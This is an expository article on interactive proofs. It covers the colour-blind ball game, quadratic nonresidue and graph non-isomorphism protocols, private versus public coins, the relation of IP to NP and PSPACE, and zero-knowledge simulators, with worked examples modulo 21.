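# Interactive proofs: what a verifier can learn by asking questions

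## What is an interactive proof?

An interactive proof is a conversation in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true. The prover may have enormous computing power, but the verifier doesn't have to trust it. The verifier, which has little time for computation, asks the prover randomly chosen questions, checks the answers, and then accepts or rejects the claim. If the rules are well designed, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but a dishonest one, however clever, can almost never get a false claim accepted. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the idea, which belongs to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Cryptographers adopted it early, and researchers have more recently begun to apply it to artificial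 intelligence. *Verification in ML* (Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, treats a company that trains a model as the prover and the client who receives the model as the verifier.

A standard example uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other is green. The verifier is red-green colour-blind and suspects that the balls are the same colour. The prover says that they are different colours. The verifier holds one ball in each hand, shows them to the prover and puts them behind his back. He uses a coin toss that the prover cannot see to decide whether to swap them. He then shows the balls again and asks the prover whether he swapped them.

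If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly by looking. If they are the same, the balls look identical whichever way the coin landed, so any answer she gives is right with probability 1/2. The prover and verifier play 20 times, with a fresh toss each time. A lying prover answers correctly all 20 times with probability (1/2)^20, which is 1 in 1,048,576.

The verifier compares the prover's answers with his own memory of the coin tosses and never checks a colour himself. The prover could not keep matching that memory unless she saw a difference that he cannot see. The argument depends on the tosses being secret. If he swapped the balls at every second turn, a liar would soon notice the pattern. *Proofs Probable*, a profile of Goldwasser and Micali in Communications of the ACM, explains that in interactive proofs generally, random questions stop the prover from preparing answers or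 repeating those from an earlier round.

The figure of 1 in 1,048,576 is the probability that a false claim would survive the test. It is not the probability that the balls have the same colour, which also depends on how likely that was before the game.

### Claims and written proofs

Complexity theorists express every claim as a statement that a string of symbols, x, belongs to a set of strings, L, called a language. The string represents the object of the claim, and the language contains every string for which the claim is true. For example, "the number N is the product of two primes" becomes "the string N belongs to the language of products of two primes". Any theorem can take this form, as Babai and Moran (1988) remark in *Arthur-Merlin Games*.

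The length of the string, n, measures the size of the task. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. This is the usual formal meaning of "fast". For n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2^n is about 10^30. When the input is a number, n is its number of digits, so trying every possible divisor up to the square root takes far more than polynomial time. For a 300-digit number, there are about 10^150 candidates to try.

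A written proof fits the same framework. The prover sends one string, and a fast verifier that tosses no coins reads it and decides whether to accept. NP is the class of languages that have such proofs. For every x in L, some proof w of length polynomial in n makes the verifier accept, and for x outside L, no string does. The definition does not limit how much work the prover may do to find w. Goldwasser and her co-authors illustrate this in the MIT notes with factorisation. A prover who claims that N is the product of two large primes sends the primes p and q, and the verifier multiplies them. (A careful verifier also confirms that p and q are prime, for which fast tests exist.) Finding p and q may take the prover a very long time, but checking them is quick.

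NP requires only that a short proof exist, and the most obvious proof of a claim may be hopelessly long. László Babai, a co-inventor of interactive proofs, illustrates this with a fable in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*. King Arthur wants to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies, pairing only people who are interested in each other. The magician Merlin sees at once that this is impossible. He first proves it by going through all 150! pairings and marking an unsuitable couple in each, but nobody could live long enough to read that proof. His second proof names 79 knights who, between them, have a mutual interest with only 78 ladies, and Arthur checks it quickly. Arthur then asks for a seating of the knights at the Round Table in which all neighbours keep the peace. This is also impossible, but Merlin has no short proof of it. Nobody knows a general way to write short proofs that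 such seatings don't exist, and most complexity theorists believe that there is no such way.

### From the book to the classroom

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff observed that NP covers only proofs that can be "written down in a book". They wanted to cover those that can be "explained in class" too. A lecturer only has to answer the questions students ask, while someone writing a book has the much harder task of answering in advance every question a reader might ask. The three researchers still required, as for a written proof, that true theorems be provable, that false ones not be, and that checking be easy however long the prover has worked.

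However, asking questions adds nothing if the verifier uses no randomness, as Arora and Barak (2007) show in *Computational Complexity*, a textbook draft. Each question follows from the claim and the earlier answers, so the prover can work out every question in advance and send the entire conversation as a single message. The verifier then checks that the questions are the ones it would have asked and that it would have accepted at the end. Every claim that can be established this way therefore has a short written proof, and the class is again NP.

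Goldwasser and her colleagues therefore gave the verifier coins. In doing so they gave up certainty, because a lying prover may now guess well.

### The definition

The prover and verifier both receive the string x and then take turns sending messages. The verifier's messages may depend on x, the messages so far and its coin tosses. Its total running time must be polynomial in n, which also limits the number and length of the messages it can handle. The prover may use any amount of computation. Arora and Barak count each message as a round, whereas the 1985 paper counts a question and its answer together as one turn. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects.

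A language L has an interactive proof if some polynomial-time verifier meets two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If x is in L, there is a prover strategy with which the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- **Soundness.** If x is not in L, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever strategy the prover uses.

IP (interactive polynomial time) is the class of all languages with an interactive proof. It contains NP, because a written proof is an interactive proof with one message and no error. IP later turned out to equal PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. The soundness error is the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. In the ball game, an honest prover always succeeds, so completeness is 1. The soundness error is 1/2 after one question, which is too high for the definition, and 1/4 after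 two.

Completeness requires one good strategy for the prover, but soundness must hold against every strategy, including those that nobody has thought of and those that no computer could carry out. The verifier therefore does not need to predict how a prover might cheat or know what kind of machine it is dealing with. As Goldwasser and her colleagues stress, it needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. The guarantee is the same if the prover also tosses coins, because a prover that acts at random does no better than the best of the fixed strategies it chooses among.

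That trust is necessary because the guarantee fails if the prover can predict the coins. The guarantee also does not automatically extend to anyone else. A film of the ball game would not convince a sceptic, because the two players could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Babai and Moran recognised this problem and, for the simplest conversations, suggested using a random string that everyone accepts, such as the output of a Geiger counter.

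The verifier also learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance. The definition requires the prover to demonstrate true claims, but not to demonstrate that a claim is false. A verifier rejects when it has not received convincing evidence, either because the claim is false or because the prover was incompetent.

### Making the error small

An error of 1/3 is too high in practice, but repetition reduces it quickly. The simple case is one-sided error, where an honest prover never fails. The verifier runs the conversation k times with fresh random coins and rejects at the first failure. If one run has soundness error s, k runs have soundness error s^k. Arora and Barak give the example of a taste test, in which a woman claims she can tell Coca-Cola from Pepsi and has to identify two unmarked cups 50 times in a row. Someone who cannot taste the difference passes with probability (1/2)^50,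 which is less than 1 in 10^15.

With two-sided error, the honest prover sometimes fails too, so the strict rule works badly. A prover that succeeds in each run with probability 2/3 passes all 20 runs only about once in 3,300 attempts. The verifier takes a majority vote instead. With three runs, the probability of accepting a true claim rises from 2/3 to 20/27, or 74%, and that of accepting a false one falls from 1/3 to 7/27, or 26%. The gap widens with more runs because the share of successful runs settles near its expected value, which is above one half for a true claim and below one half for a false one. By Hoeffding's inequality, both error probabilities are below e^(−k/18) for an odd number of runs k, so 251 runs bring each of them under one in a million.

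The verifier flips new coins in each run, so soundness limits a cheating prover's chance of success to 1/3 whatever it learned from earlier runs. The thresholds 2/3 and 1/3 are therefore a convention. The original definition required errors that shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n, and repeating a protocol that meets the 2/3 and 1/3 thresholds enough times achieves this.

Arora and Barak report that any interactive proof can be redesigned so that the honest prover never fails, although this is not easy to show. But eliminating the soundness error from every interactive proof would shrink IP to NP. If no sequence of coin tosses ever led the verifier to accept a false claim, the record of one successful conversation, including the coins, would itself be a written proof.

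To consider whether the result is still a proof, Babai and Moran compared it with what mathematicians already accept. If a random test exposes a 300-digit composite number more than half the time, the probability that such a number passes 1,000 independent tests is below 2^−1000, which is smaller than the probability of several hardware failures at once. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to over 5,000 pages in many separate publications, and nobody can quantify the chance that it contains a serious mistake. The comparison favours the random tests only if the coin tosses are truly independent, and Babai and Moran concede that one may question the notion of independence too.

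### Two papers in one year

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced one version of interactive proofs at the 1985 ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, and Babai independently introduced another at the same conference. Babai was studying problems about groups of matrices that nobody could place in NP, and he wanted the smallest extension of NP that would include them. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted the broadest notion of an efficiently checkable proof. They also wanted to measure how much knowledge a proof gives away, which led them to zero-knowledge proofs. These convince the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

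Babai called his version an Arthur-Merlin game, with Arthur as the verifier and Merlin as the prover. Merlin sees all of Arthur's coin tosses, so the coins are public. In the version by Goldwasser and her colleagues, the verifier can keep its coins private. The ball game would not work with public coins, because the prover could read the answer off the coin. Surprisingly, Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that verifiers with public coins can check exactly the same claims as verifiers with private coins, using different protocols.

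The journal version of Babai's paper appeared in 1988, with Shlomo Moran as co-author. The other paper's followed in February 1989, three and a half years after the journal received it. The two articles shared the 1993 Gödel Prize, an award for papers in theoretical computer science, for what Parberry (1999), in *1993 Gödel Prize*, describes as a new framework for the question of what constitutes a mathematical proof. Goldwasser and Micali also received the 2012 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science (Computational Complexity, *Turing Award to Shafi and Silvio*, 2013). The award was mainly for their work on the foundations of cryptography, but the citation, which the Weizmann Institute reproduced, also names "new methods for efficient verification of mathematical proofs".

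The 1985 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff gave no example of a claim that has an interactive proof but no known short written one. Its first worked example, a problem about square roots in modular arithmetic, was already in NP. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), credits two groups with the first examples not known to be in NP. Babai and Endre Szemerédi found theirs among matrix groups, and Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found the best-known one, that two given networks differ in structure.

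## What can a verifier learn by asking that it cannot learn by reading?

The problem about square roots, the first example in the 1985 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, is in NP, so a verifier doesn't need to ask questions. It is still a good place to begin because you can check it by hand with small numbers.

### Squares modulo 21

Two numbers are equal modulo N if they leave the same remainder when divided by N. A number y that shares no factor with N is a square modulo N (a quadratic residue) if r² = y modulo N for some r. Otherwise y is a nonsquare (a quadratic nonresidue). If N is large and its prime factors are secret, nobody knows a fast way to tell the squares from all the nonsquares. A quick test, the Jacobi symbol, identifies only some of the nonsquares.

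Let N be 21, and let the prover claim that 5 is a nonsquare. The claim is true, but 5 is one of the nonsquares that the Jacobi symbol does not detect. Twelve numbers below 21 share no factor with it. The table groups them by their squares and also gives each square multiplied by 5 and by 4, all modulo 21.

| r | r² | 5r² | 4r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 13, 20 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2, 5, 16, 19 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
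| 4, 10, 11, 17 | 16 | 17 | 1 |

In the protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier picks one of the twelve values of r at random and tosses a coin that the prover cannot see. If the coin lands heads, the verifier sends r², which is 1, 4 or 16. If it lands tails, the verifier sends 5r², which is 5, 17 or 20. The prover has to say how the coin landed, and the verifier rejects if the answer is wrong.

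The two lists have no number in common, and this is true for every nonsquare y, because if y times r² equalled some square s², y would be the square of s/r. An honest prover can therefore always answer correctly by working out whether the number it received is a square. This is easy for a prover who knows that 21 = 3 × 7, since a number is a square modulo 21 exactly when it is a square both modulo 3 and modulo 7. For example, 20 leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, and 2 is not a square modulo 3, so the coin must have shown tails.

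Suppose a dishonest prover claims 4 is a nonsquare, although 4 = 2². The verifier sends 4r² on tails, and the last column of the table shows that these values are the same three numbers as in the column of squares. Each has probability 1/3 whichever way the coin landed. If the verifier sends 16, it may have squared 4, 10, 11 or 17, or it may have squared 2, 5, 16 or 19 and multiplied by 4. The prover cannot tell how the coin landed, however much computing power it has, so it guesses correctly with probability 1/2.

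The verifier asks as many of these questions as N has binary digits, all in one message. In binary, 21 is 10101, so the verifier asks five questions and the soundness error is 1/32. For a modulus of 2,048 binary digits, the error is 2^−2048.

The written proof that 5 is a nonsquare consists of the factors 3 and 7. The verifier multiplies them and checks that 5 is not a square modulo 3. Every written proof of such claims that Goldwasser and her colleagues knew in 1985 revealed the factors of N, but the prover in the conversation never sends them. So asking can be useful even when a written proof exists, because it may let the prover keep something secret.

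### A path and a star

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, apply the same idea to a prover's claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, for which nobody knows a short written proof. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other.

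Two graphs have the vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4. The path has the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and the star has the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. The verifier secretly picks one by a coin toss, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover. If the prover receives the edges 2–4, 1–4 and 1–3, it can arrange them as 2–4–1–3 and answer "path". If it receives 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, it sees that all three edges meet at vertex 3 and answers "star".

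If the two graphs were isomorphic, such as two four-vertex paths with different labels, the prover could only guess the verifier's coin. Four labels can form 12 different paths, and a random shuffle of either graph produces each with probability 1/12, so the verifier's message would be independent of the coin. Goldreich and colleagues let the verifier send m shuffled graphs at once, where m is the number of edges. This makes the soundness error 2^−m, which is 1/8 for graphs with three edges and less than one in 10^30 for graphs with 100. A fast machine that can call a solver for graph isomorphism is enough for the honest prover, so it does not need unlimited computing power.

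A relabelling that turns one graph into the other is a short written proof that the two are isomorphic. It is harder to prove in writing that two graphs are not isomorphic. For the path and the star, it is enough to point out that only the star has a vertex with three edges. Such features separate many pairs of graphs, but nobody has found a set of quickly checkable features that separates every non-isomorphic pair. Without one, the obvious proof has to rule out all n! relabellings, which is 24 for four vertices and about 9 × 10^157 for 100. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), lecture notes from MIT, gives this number as the reason the claim appears hard to check with a written proof.

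In 2015 Babai announced an algorithm for graph isomorphism whose running time grows only slightly faster than any polynomial. A record of its steps would be a written proof that two graphs are not isomorphic. It would be far shorter than a list of all n! failed matchings, but still longer than the polynomial length NP allows.

### What the coins and the prover contribute

In both protocols, as in the ball game, the verifier already knows the right answer and learns only whether the prover can give it. This test depends on the verifier's coins and on tolerating a small risk of accepting a false claim. As the previous section explained, a verifier that has no coins, or that never accepts a false claim, can check only claims in NP. Goldreich and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove the soundness error from a protocol for graph non-isomorphism unless the problem is in NP.

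Coins are also of little use without a prover. A verifier can shuffle graphs on its own, but it already knows which graph each shuffled copy came from. Alone, it can decide only the problems that a fast randomised algorithm solves with small error, a class called BPP. Arora and Barak note that under reasonable conjectures BPP equals P, the class of problems that fast algorithms solve without coins. If so, neither coins nor questions add anything alone, and the extra power comes from combining them.

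The order also matters. If the prover has to finish speaking before the verifier tosses its coins, the verifier can use randomness to check a written proof but cannot ask anything. Babai and Moran call the class of claims provable this way MA, for Merlin followed by Arthur. It contains both NP and BPP. The graph protocol is different because the prover has to respond to coins the verifier has already tossed.

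### Why a recording convinces nobody else

Suppose someone publishes the record of a conversation in which a prover claimed that 4 is a nonsquare modulo 21. The verifier sent 16, 1 and 4, and the prover answered "heads, tails, tails". The record also includes the verifier's secret calculations. The verifier squared 4 to get 16, squared 4 and multiplied by 4 to get 1, and squared 1 and multiplied by 4 to get 4. Every answer is correct even though the claim is false.

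Anyone could have written this record without a prover by tossing the coins first and copying them into the answers, as Goldwasser and colleagues describe. When the claim is true and the verifier follows the rules, this procedure produces each possible record with the same probability as a real conversation does, so an onlooker cannot tell a real record from a forged one. The simulators that define zero-knowledge build on this observation.

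The answers persuade the verifier because they came from a prover that had not seen the verifier's coin flips. The verifier knows this because it kept the flips secret, whereas an onlooker has to trust that it did.

Babai and Moran point out, under the heading "Inheriting Forefathers' Proofs", that later generations can check a written proof but cannot question a dead prover. They propose using an agreed random string, such as a Geiger counter's output, but this works only if the string comes first and the prover replies once. If the prover must send a message before the string is chosen and then reply to it, later readers cannot tell whether the prover already knew the string when it sent that message. For these cases, they suggest having the coins tossed by someone people generally trust, or by a committee with at least one trustworthy member.

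The remedy also seems to exclude the path-and-star protocol, which, like the ball game, depends on a secret coin.

### Replacing secret coins with public ones

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) showed in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* that Babai's Arthur-Merlin games, in which all coins are public, can prove the same claims as conversations with secret coins. A year earlier, Goldwasser and her co-authors had written that they believed the games could prove strictly fewer.

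The proof replaces the verifier's original question with one about the size of a set. In the graph protocol, the verifier now asks how many different graphs the shuffling could produce, instead of which graph it shuffled. This number is about twice as large when the two given graphs are not isomorphic, because they then lead to two separate collections of relabelled graphs, while isomorphic graphs lead to the same collection.

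Symmetry complicates the count because different labellings can give the same graph. There are 24 ways to label a path with four vertices, but reading a path backwards gives the same graph, so only 12 of the results are different. The three outer vertices of a star can change places in six ways without changing the graph, so the 24 labellings of a star give only four different graphs. The path and the star together give 16 graphs, while two isomorphic paths give 12, which is too close for a rough estimate to separate. Arora and Barak solve this by counting pairs, each made up of a relabelled graph and one of its symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the graph unchanged, including the one that moves nothing. The paths then contribute 12 × 2 = 24 pairs and the stars 4 × 6 = 24. Every graph with n vertices contributes exactly n! pairs, so the total is 2 n! for two non-isomorphic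 graphs and n! for two isomorphic ones.

The prover now has to convince the verifier that the set contains 48 items and not 24. For a graph with 100 vertices, neither side could list them, so the protocol uses a random sample:

1. The verifier picks a random hash function h, which turns every possible item into a string of k bits, and a random target string t of the same length. It sends both to the prover.
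2. The prover looks for an item in the set that h turns into t. It sends the item, together with the relabelling that produces its graph from one of the two originals.
3. The verifier checks the relabelling and the symmetry, and checks that h turns the item into t.

The prover succeeds more often if the set is larger. For a set of 48, Arora and Barak's rule gives k = 7, so there are 128 possible targets. If the set has only 24 items, h can map them to at most 24 different strings, so the probability that t is one of them is at most 24/128, or about 19%.

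Suppose the set has 48 items. If h never mapped two of them to the same string, the probability that one lands on t would be 48/128, or 37.5%. To keep such collisions rare, the verifier draws h from a pairwise independent family, which means that any two different items land on any two given strings with probability 1/128², as they would if h assigned strings at random. (One such family computes ax + b for random a and b in a finite field and, if necessary, cuts the result to k bits.) There are 1,128 ways to choose two of the 48 items, so the probability that some two both land on t is at most 1,128/16,384, or about 7%. Subtracting this from 37.5% shows that an honest prover succeeds at least 30% of the time.

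The verifier repeats the test and accepts if the prover succeeds in at least a quarter of the runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 runs bring both error probabilities below 0.3%.

The prover sees h and t and can search for as long as it wants, but this does not help it cheat, because the two graphs determined the set before the verifier tossed any coins. If h maps no item in the set to t, no search will find one. The coins must still be unpredictable until the claim is made, but they no longer have to be secret afterwards.

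The general theorem works on the same principle, with coin sequences in place of graphs. The prover shows that a large number of these sequences would have led the original verifier to accept. The argument has to proceed message by message, but it adds at most two messages to the conversation. A theorem of Babai's then shortens any public-coin conversation with a fixed number of messages to two, a random string from the verifier and a reply from the prover. The class of claims provable in this way is called AM, and it includes graph non-isomorphism. Babai and Moran's Geiger counter could therefore supply the random string for a proof of non-isomorphism that later generations could check.

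Public coins make more work for the honest prover. In the secret-coin protocol it only has to recognise a shuffled graph, but in the set-size protocol it has to find an item that lands on a given string, which appears to be harder than deciding whether graphs are isomorphic. *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) studies this extra work for protocols in which the honest prover must run in polynomial time. The Goldwasser-Sipser conversion can increase the prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. The paper shows that no general method that uses the original protocol as a black box can avoid this, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

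However, Arnon and Rothblum give an efficient conversion for protocols where one can quickly estimate how many of the verifier's coin sequences fit a partial transcript. These include every protocol whose verifier tosses so few coins that the prover can try all the possible sequences.

Researchers have kept both definitions. Goldwasser and colleagues found it easier to design protocols with secret coins and easier to prove general theorems with public ones.

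### Has anyone proved that reading is not enough?

Gozon and Tian say that IP is bigger than NP. Most complexity theorists would agree, but nobody has proved it. Both classes contain P and lie within PSPACE, so if P equalled PSPACE, all four classes would be equal. Proving that some claims can be verified only by asking questions would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE differ, which is a famous open problem.

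Graph non-isomorphism may not remain an example of the difference between asking and reading. Goldreich and colleagues report an observation by Sipser that brings it close to NP. If a pair of graphs takes n bits to write down, there are at most 2^n possible inputs. The verifier can repeat the two-message protocol until a random string gives the wrong result on any given input with probability below 2^−(n+1). The probability that the string gives the wrong result on at least one of the 2^n inputs is then below 1/2, so more than half of all strings are reliable for every pair of graphs of that size. A verifier given one of these strings would not need to toss coins, and the prover's reply would be an ordinary written proof. However, nobody knows a fast method that is certain to produce a reliable string.

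Nobody knows how to prove graph non-isomorphism briefly in writing, but later work on removing randomness from algorithms gives good reason to think it can be done. This work rests on the assumption that some problems solvable in exponential time require exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits may guess a solution and check it. Many complexity theorists find this plausible. If it holds, AM equals NP, and every claim that has a two-message proof, including graph non-isomorphism, also has a short written proof.

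The case for a permanent gap between asking and reading depends on longer conversations. When the number of messages may grow with the input, IP equals PSPACE, a result the sum-check protocol helped to prove. If IP also equaled NP, every problem solvable with polynomial memory would have short written proofs, which few theorists expect. This evidence did not yet exist in 1988, when Babai and Moran observed that every natural problem known to have a long public-coin proof also had a two-message one.

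Two-message proofs probably cover much less than PSPACE. The class coNP consists of claims that, when false, have a short written disproof. One example is "this logical formula has no solution", which any solution would disprove. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showed that if two-message proofs covered all of coNP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes built on top of NP, and most theorists believe these classes are all different.

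This result also bears on whether graph isomorphism is NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into it. If it were, every claim in coNP would translate into a claim that two graphs are not isomorphic. The graph protocol would then prove all of these claims in two messages, and the hierarchy would collapse. Goldreich and colleagues take this as support for the belief that graph isomorphism is not among the hardest problems in NP, and Babai and Moran called it the strongest evidence yet.

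Researchers have proved separations in restricted or altered settings. In one, all parties can consult the same oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Babai and Moran cite an oracle by Santha relative to which AM contains claims that lie outside both NP and MA. With that oracle, a verifier that can ask a question is provably stronger than one that can only read a proof, with or without coin tosses.

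Whether AM and NP are equal depends on the oracle, however. Babai and Moran also show that the two are equal relative to almost every randomly chosen oracle. An argument that works the same way for every oracle therefore cannot settle whether they are equal without one. A result that holds relative to an oracle can also be false without it. Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which even long conversations cannot prove everything in coNP, but without an oracle they can, because PSPACE contains coNP.

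Limiting the verifier's memory gives results that need neither an oracle nor an unproved assumption. Without coins, a verifier that has a fixed amount of memory, however long the input, and reads each of the prover's messages once can check membership only in the regular languages. These do not include the language of palindromes (strings that read the same in both directions). *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins* concerns verifiers of this kind that toss public coins and may also keep a constant number of coins secret. The secret coins considerably enlarge the class of languages that the verifier can check. With them, it can check exactly the languages in P in polynomial time and with arbitrarily small error. The equivalence of secret and public coins therefore depends on the verifier having enough memory.

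## How can a prover convince a verifier without revealing anything else?

A written proof usually reveals more than the truth of the claim. The factors 3 and 7 prove that 5 is a nonsquare modulo 21, but they also let the reader test every other number modulo 21. A relabelling proves that two graphs are isomorphic, and anyone who receives it can then prove this to others. A prover may have good reason not to reveal so much, for instance if it uses the proof as a password. Zero-knowledge proofs let it convince the verifier without revealing anything else. Their definition grew out of the forged record in the nonsquare protocol. If the verifier could have written the whole record itself, it has learned nothing new from the prover.

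### The reporter and the police officer

In their 1985 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish knowledge from information. If someone sends you 100 random bits, you get 100 bits of information but no knowledge, because you could have generated random bits yourself by tossing coins. A message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation you could not have carried out.

They illustrate this with a reporter deciding whether to call a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can produce the same conversations at home, with the same probabilities, as he would have with the officer, he will learn nothing from the call and need not make it. If he can produce a faithful conversation only with probability 1/4, the call may give him up to two bits of knowledge. If his chance is 1 in 2^100, it may give him up to 100 bits, and he should call. A dishonest reporter may ask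 trick questions, but a skilful officer reveals no more to him than to an honest one.

The formal definition replaces the reporter at his typewriter with a simulator, a fast algorithm that receives the claim but has no contact with the prover. A protocol is zero-knowledge if, for every fast verifier, honest or not, there is a simulator that reproduces the verifier's view of the conversation whenever the claim is true. The simulator's output must have the same probability distribution as the real view, or one close enough that nobody can exploit the difference. The definition doesn't cover false claims because the honest prover does not try to prove them.

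The view includes the verifier's coin tosses as well as the messages. Goldwasser and colleagues show why in the 1989 journal version, using a protocol in which the verifier picks a random number, sends its square modulo N, and receives a random square root in return. Let N be 21, and suppose the verifier picks 2 and sends 4. The prover returns 2, 5, 16 or 19, each with probability 1/4. Anyone could forge the messages "4" and "5" by squaring 5, so the messages alone seem harmless. But a verifier that remembers its 2 can compute 5 − 2 = 3, which is a factor of 21. The answer 16 also reveals a factor, since 16 − 2 = 14 shares the factor 7 with 21. The prover therefore gives away the factors half the time.

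### How good must the imitation be?

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who receives samples of either real or simulated views and has to decide which they are. In perfect zero-knowledge, the two distributions are identical, so no judge can do better than guessing. In statistical zero-knowledge, they may differ slightly, but even a judge with unlimited time can do barely better than guessing from any polynomial number of samples. Computational zero-knowledge requires only that judges limited to polynomial time be unable to tell the two apart.

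As an example of a statistical difference, suppose one source produces every 100-bit string with equal probability, and a second differs only in that it never produces the string of 100 zeros and produces the string of 100 ones twice as often. The probabilities differ by a total of 2^−99, so a judge would need an enormous number of samples to notice. Encryption illustrates the computational case. Encryptions of 0 and encryptions of 1 may have no string in common, so a judge with unlimited time could always tell them apart, but a fast judge cannot if the encryption is secure.

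### Proving that a number is a square

The simplest protocol with a perfect simulator concerns the claim that y is a square modulo N. The written proof would be a number x with x² = y. The prover knows x and wants to keep it secret. In the notation of the MIT lecture notes by Goldwasser and colleagues, with all calculations modulo N, one round runs as follows:

1. The prover picks a random number r that shares no factor with N and sends s = r².
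2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result, b = 0 or b = 1.
3. The prover sends z = r if b is 0, and z = rx if b is 1.
4. The verifier checks that z² = s if b is 0, or that z² = sy if b is 1.

Let N = 21, y = 4 and x = 2. If the prover picks r = 10, it sends s = 16, the remainder when 10² = 100 is divided by 21. If b = 0, the prover sends 10, and the verifier checks that 10² leaves remainder 16. If b = 1, the prover sends 10 × 2 = 20, and the verifier checks that 20² = 400 and 16 × 4 = 64 both leave remainder 1.

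The factor r hides x in the second answer. When the verifier sees s = 16, r may be 4, 10, 11 or 17, and multiplying these by x = 2 gives 8, 20, 1 and 13. If the prover's secret had been 5, which is another square root of 4, the same four answers would have been possible with the same probabilities, so the verifier cannot tell which root the prover knows.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that 5 is a square. If it sends s = 16, it can answer b = 0 with 4, but it cannot answer b = 1, because 16 × 5 = 80 leaves remainder 17, which has no square root. If it sends s = 20, it can answer b = 1, since 20 × 5 = 100 leaves remainder 16, but it cannot answer b = 0. No choice of s works for both, because if z₀² = s and z₁² = sy, then z₁/z₀ is a square root of y, and a nonsquare has none. The prover must send s before it learns b, so it passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Twenty rounds reduce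 the soundness error to less than one in a million.

The same division shows why the prover needs a new r in every round. If an honest prover reused r = 10 and answered both questions, it would send 10 and 20, and the verifier could compute the secret, 20/10 = 2.

### The simulator guesses the question

A simulator for an honest verifier works backwards. It tosses the coin for b first, picks the answer z at random, and then calculates the s that fits. If b = 1 and z = 5, then s × 4 must equal 25, which is 4 modulo 21, so s = 1. The record "1, then 1, then 5" passes the verifier's check, and the simulator made it without using a square root of 4.

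This is not enough if the verifier cheats. Such a verifier might compute b from s by some complicated rule, to try to obtain an answer that it could not have produced itself. The simulator then cannot predict b, so it picks a guess b′, prepares s to fit, and runs the verifier's program on s. If the program replies with b = b′, the simulator keeps the record. Otherwise it returns the program to its state before it received s, which cryptographers call rewinding, and tries again with a new guess.

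The simulator sends a random square s = z² if it guesses b′ = 0, and s = z²/y if it guesses b′ = 1, which is also a random square because y is a square. Since s has the same distribution in both cases, the guess is right with probability 1/2, whatever rule the verifier uses. The simulator therefore needs two tries per round on average, or 40 for 20 rounds. Every s is equally likely to be kept, so after the failed tries are discarded, the record has exactly the same distribution as a real conversation. This makes the protocol perfect zero-knowledge.

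A cheating prover also has to guess b, but it can't rewind the verifier, so a wrong guess leads to rejection. This is why the protocol can be sound even though anyone can simulate it.

Rewinding works because the rounds come one after another. If the prover sent 20 squares at once and received 20 bits in reply, the simulator would have to guess all the bits together, which would take about a million tries. With 2,048 rounds in parallel it would never finish. Goldreich and colleagues encountered this problem with a similar protocol for graph isomorphism, in which the prover sends a shuffled graph and the verifier picks one of the two original graphs and asks how to get the shuffled graph from it. The protocol is just as sound when run in parallel, but they could not prove that it is still zero-knowledge. They report a later result by Goldreich and Krawczyk that makes a proof by the usual method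 unlikely, because a simulator that can run the verifier's program but not look inside it would imply a fast randomised algorithm for graph isomorphism. A modified version, in which the verifier uses secret coins, has a fixed number of messages and a perfect simulator.

### What if the verifier sends 42?

An honest verifier learns nothing from the simple protocol for nonsquares, because it already knows whether it sent r² or yr². But the journal paper describes a verifier that sends 42 first, learns from the prover's reply whether 42 is a square modulo N, and then follows the rules. A simulator would have to give the same answer without the factors of N, so the protocol may not be zero-knowledge. It is only honest-verifier zero-knowledge, meaning that a simulator exists for the verifier that follows the rules. The graph protocol with the path and the star has the same weakness, because a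 dishonest verifier could send a third graph to learn which of the two originals it matches.

Goldwasser and colleagues repair the nonsquare protocol by making the verifier show that it knows how it produced its number w before the prover answers. Along with w, the verifier sends a list of pairs, each containing a random square and y times a random square, in random order. The prover tosses a coin for each pair. On heads, the verifier reveals how it made both members of the pair. On tails, it reveals a square root of w times one of the members. This root shows that the verifier made w correctly if it made the pair correctly, but does not show whether w is a square. The prover answers the original question only if all the checks succeed.

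A verifier that sends 42 can prepare each pair to pass the check for heads or the check for tails, but not both, unless it already knows whether 42 is a square. With m pairs, it gets an answer with probability at most 2^−m. If a verifier passes the checks more often than that, the simulator can rewind it, toss new coins for the pairs, and obtain both kinds of reply for the same pair. From these it calculates whether w is a square and gives the prover's answer. The repair doesn't help a dishonest prover. If y is a square, both members of every pair are random squares, so the verifier's replies have the same probabilities whichever way it made w.

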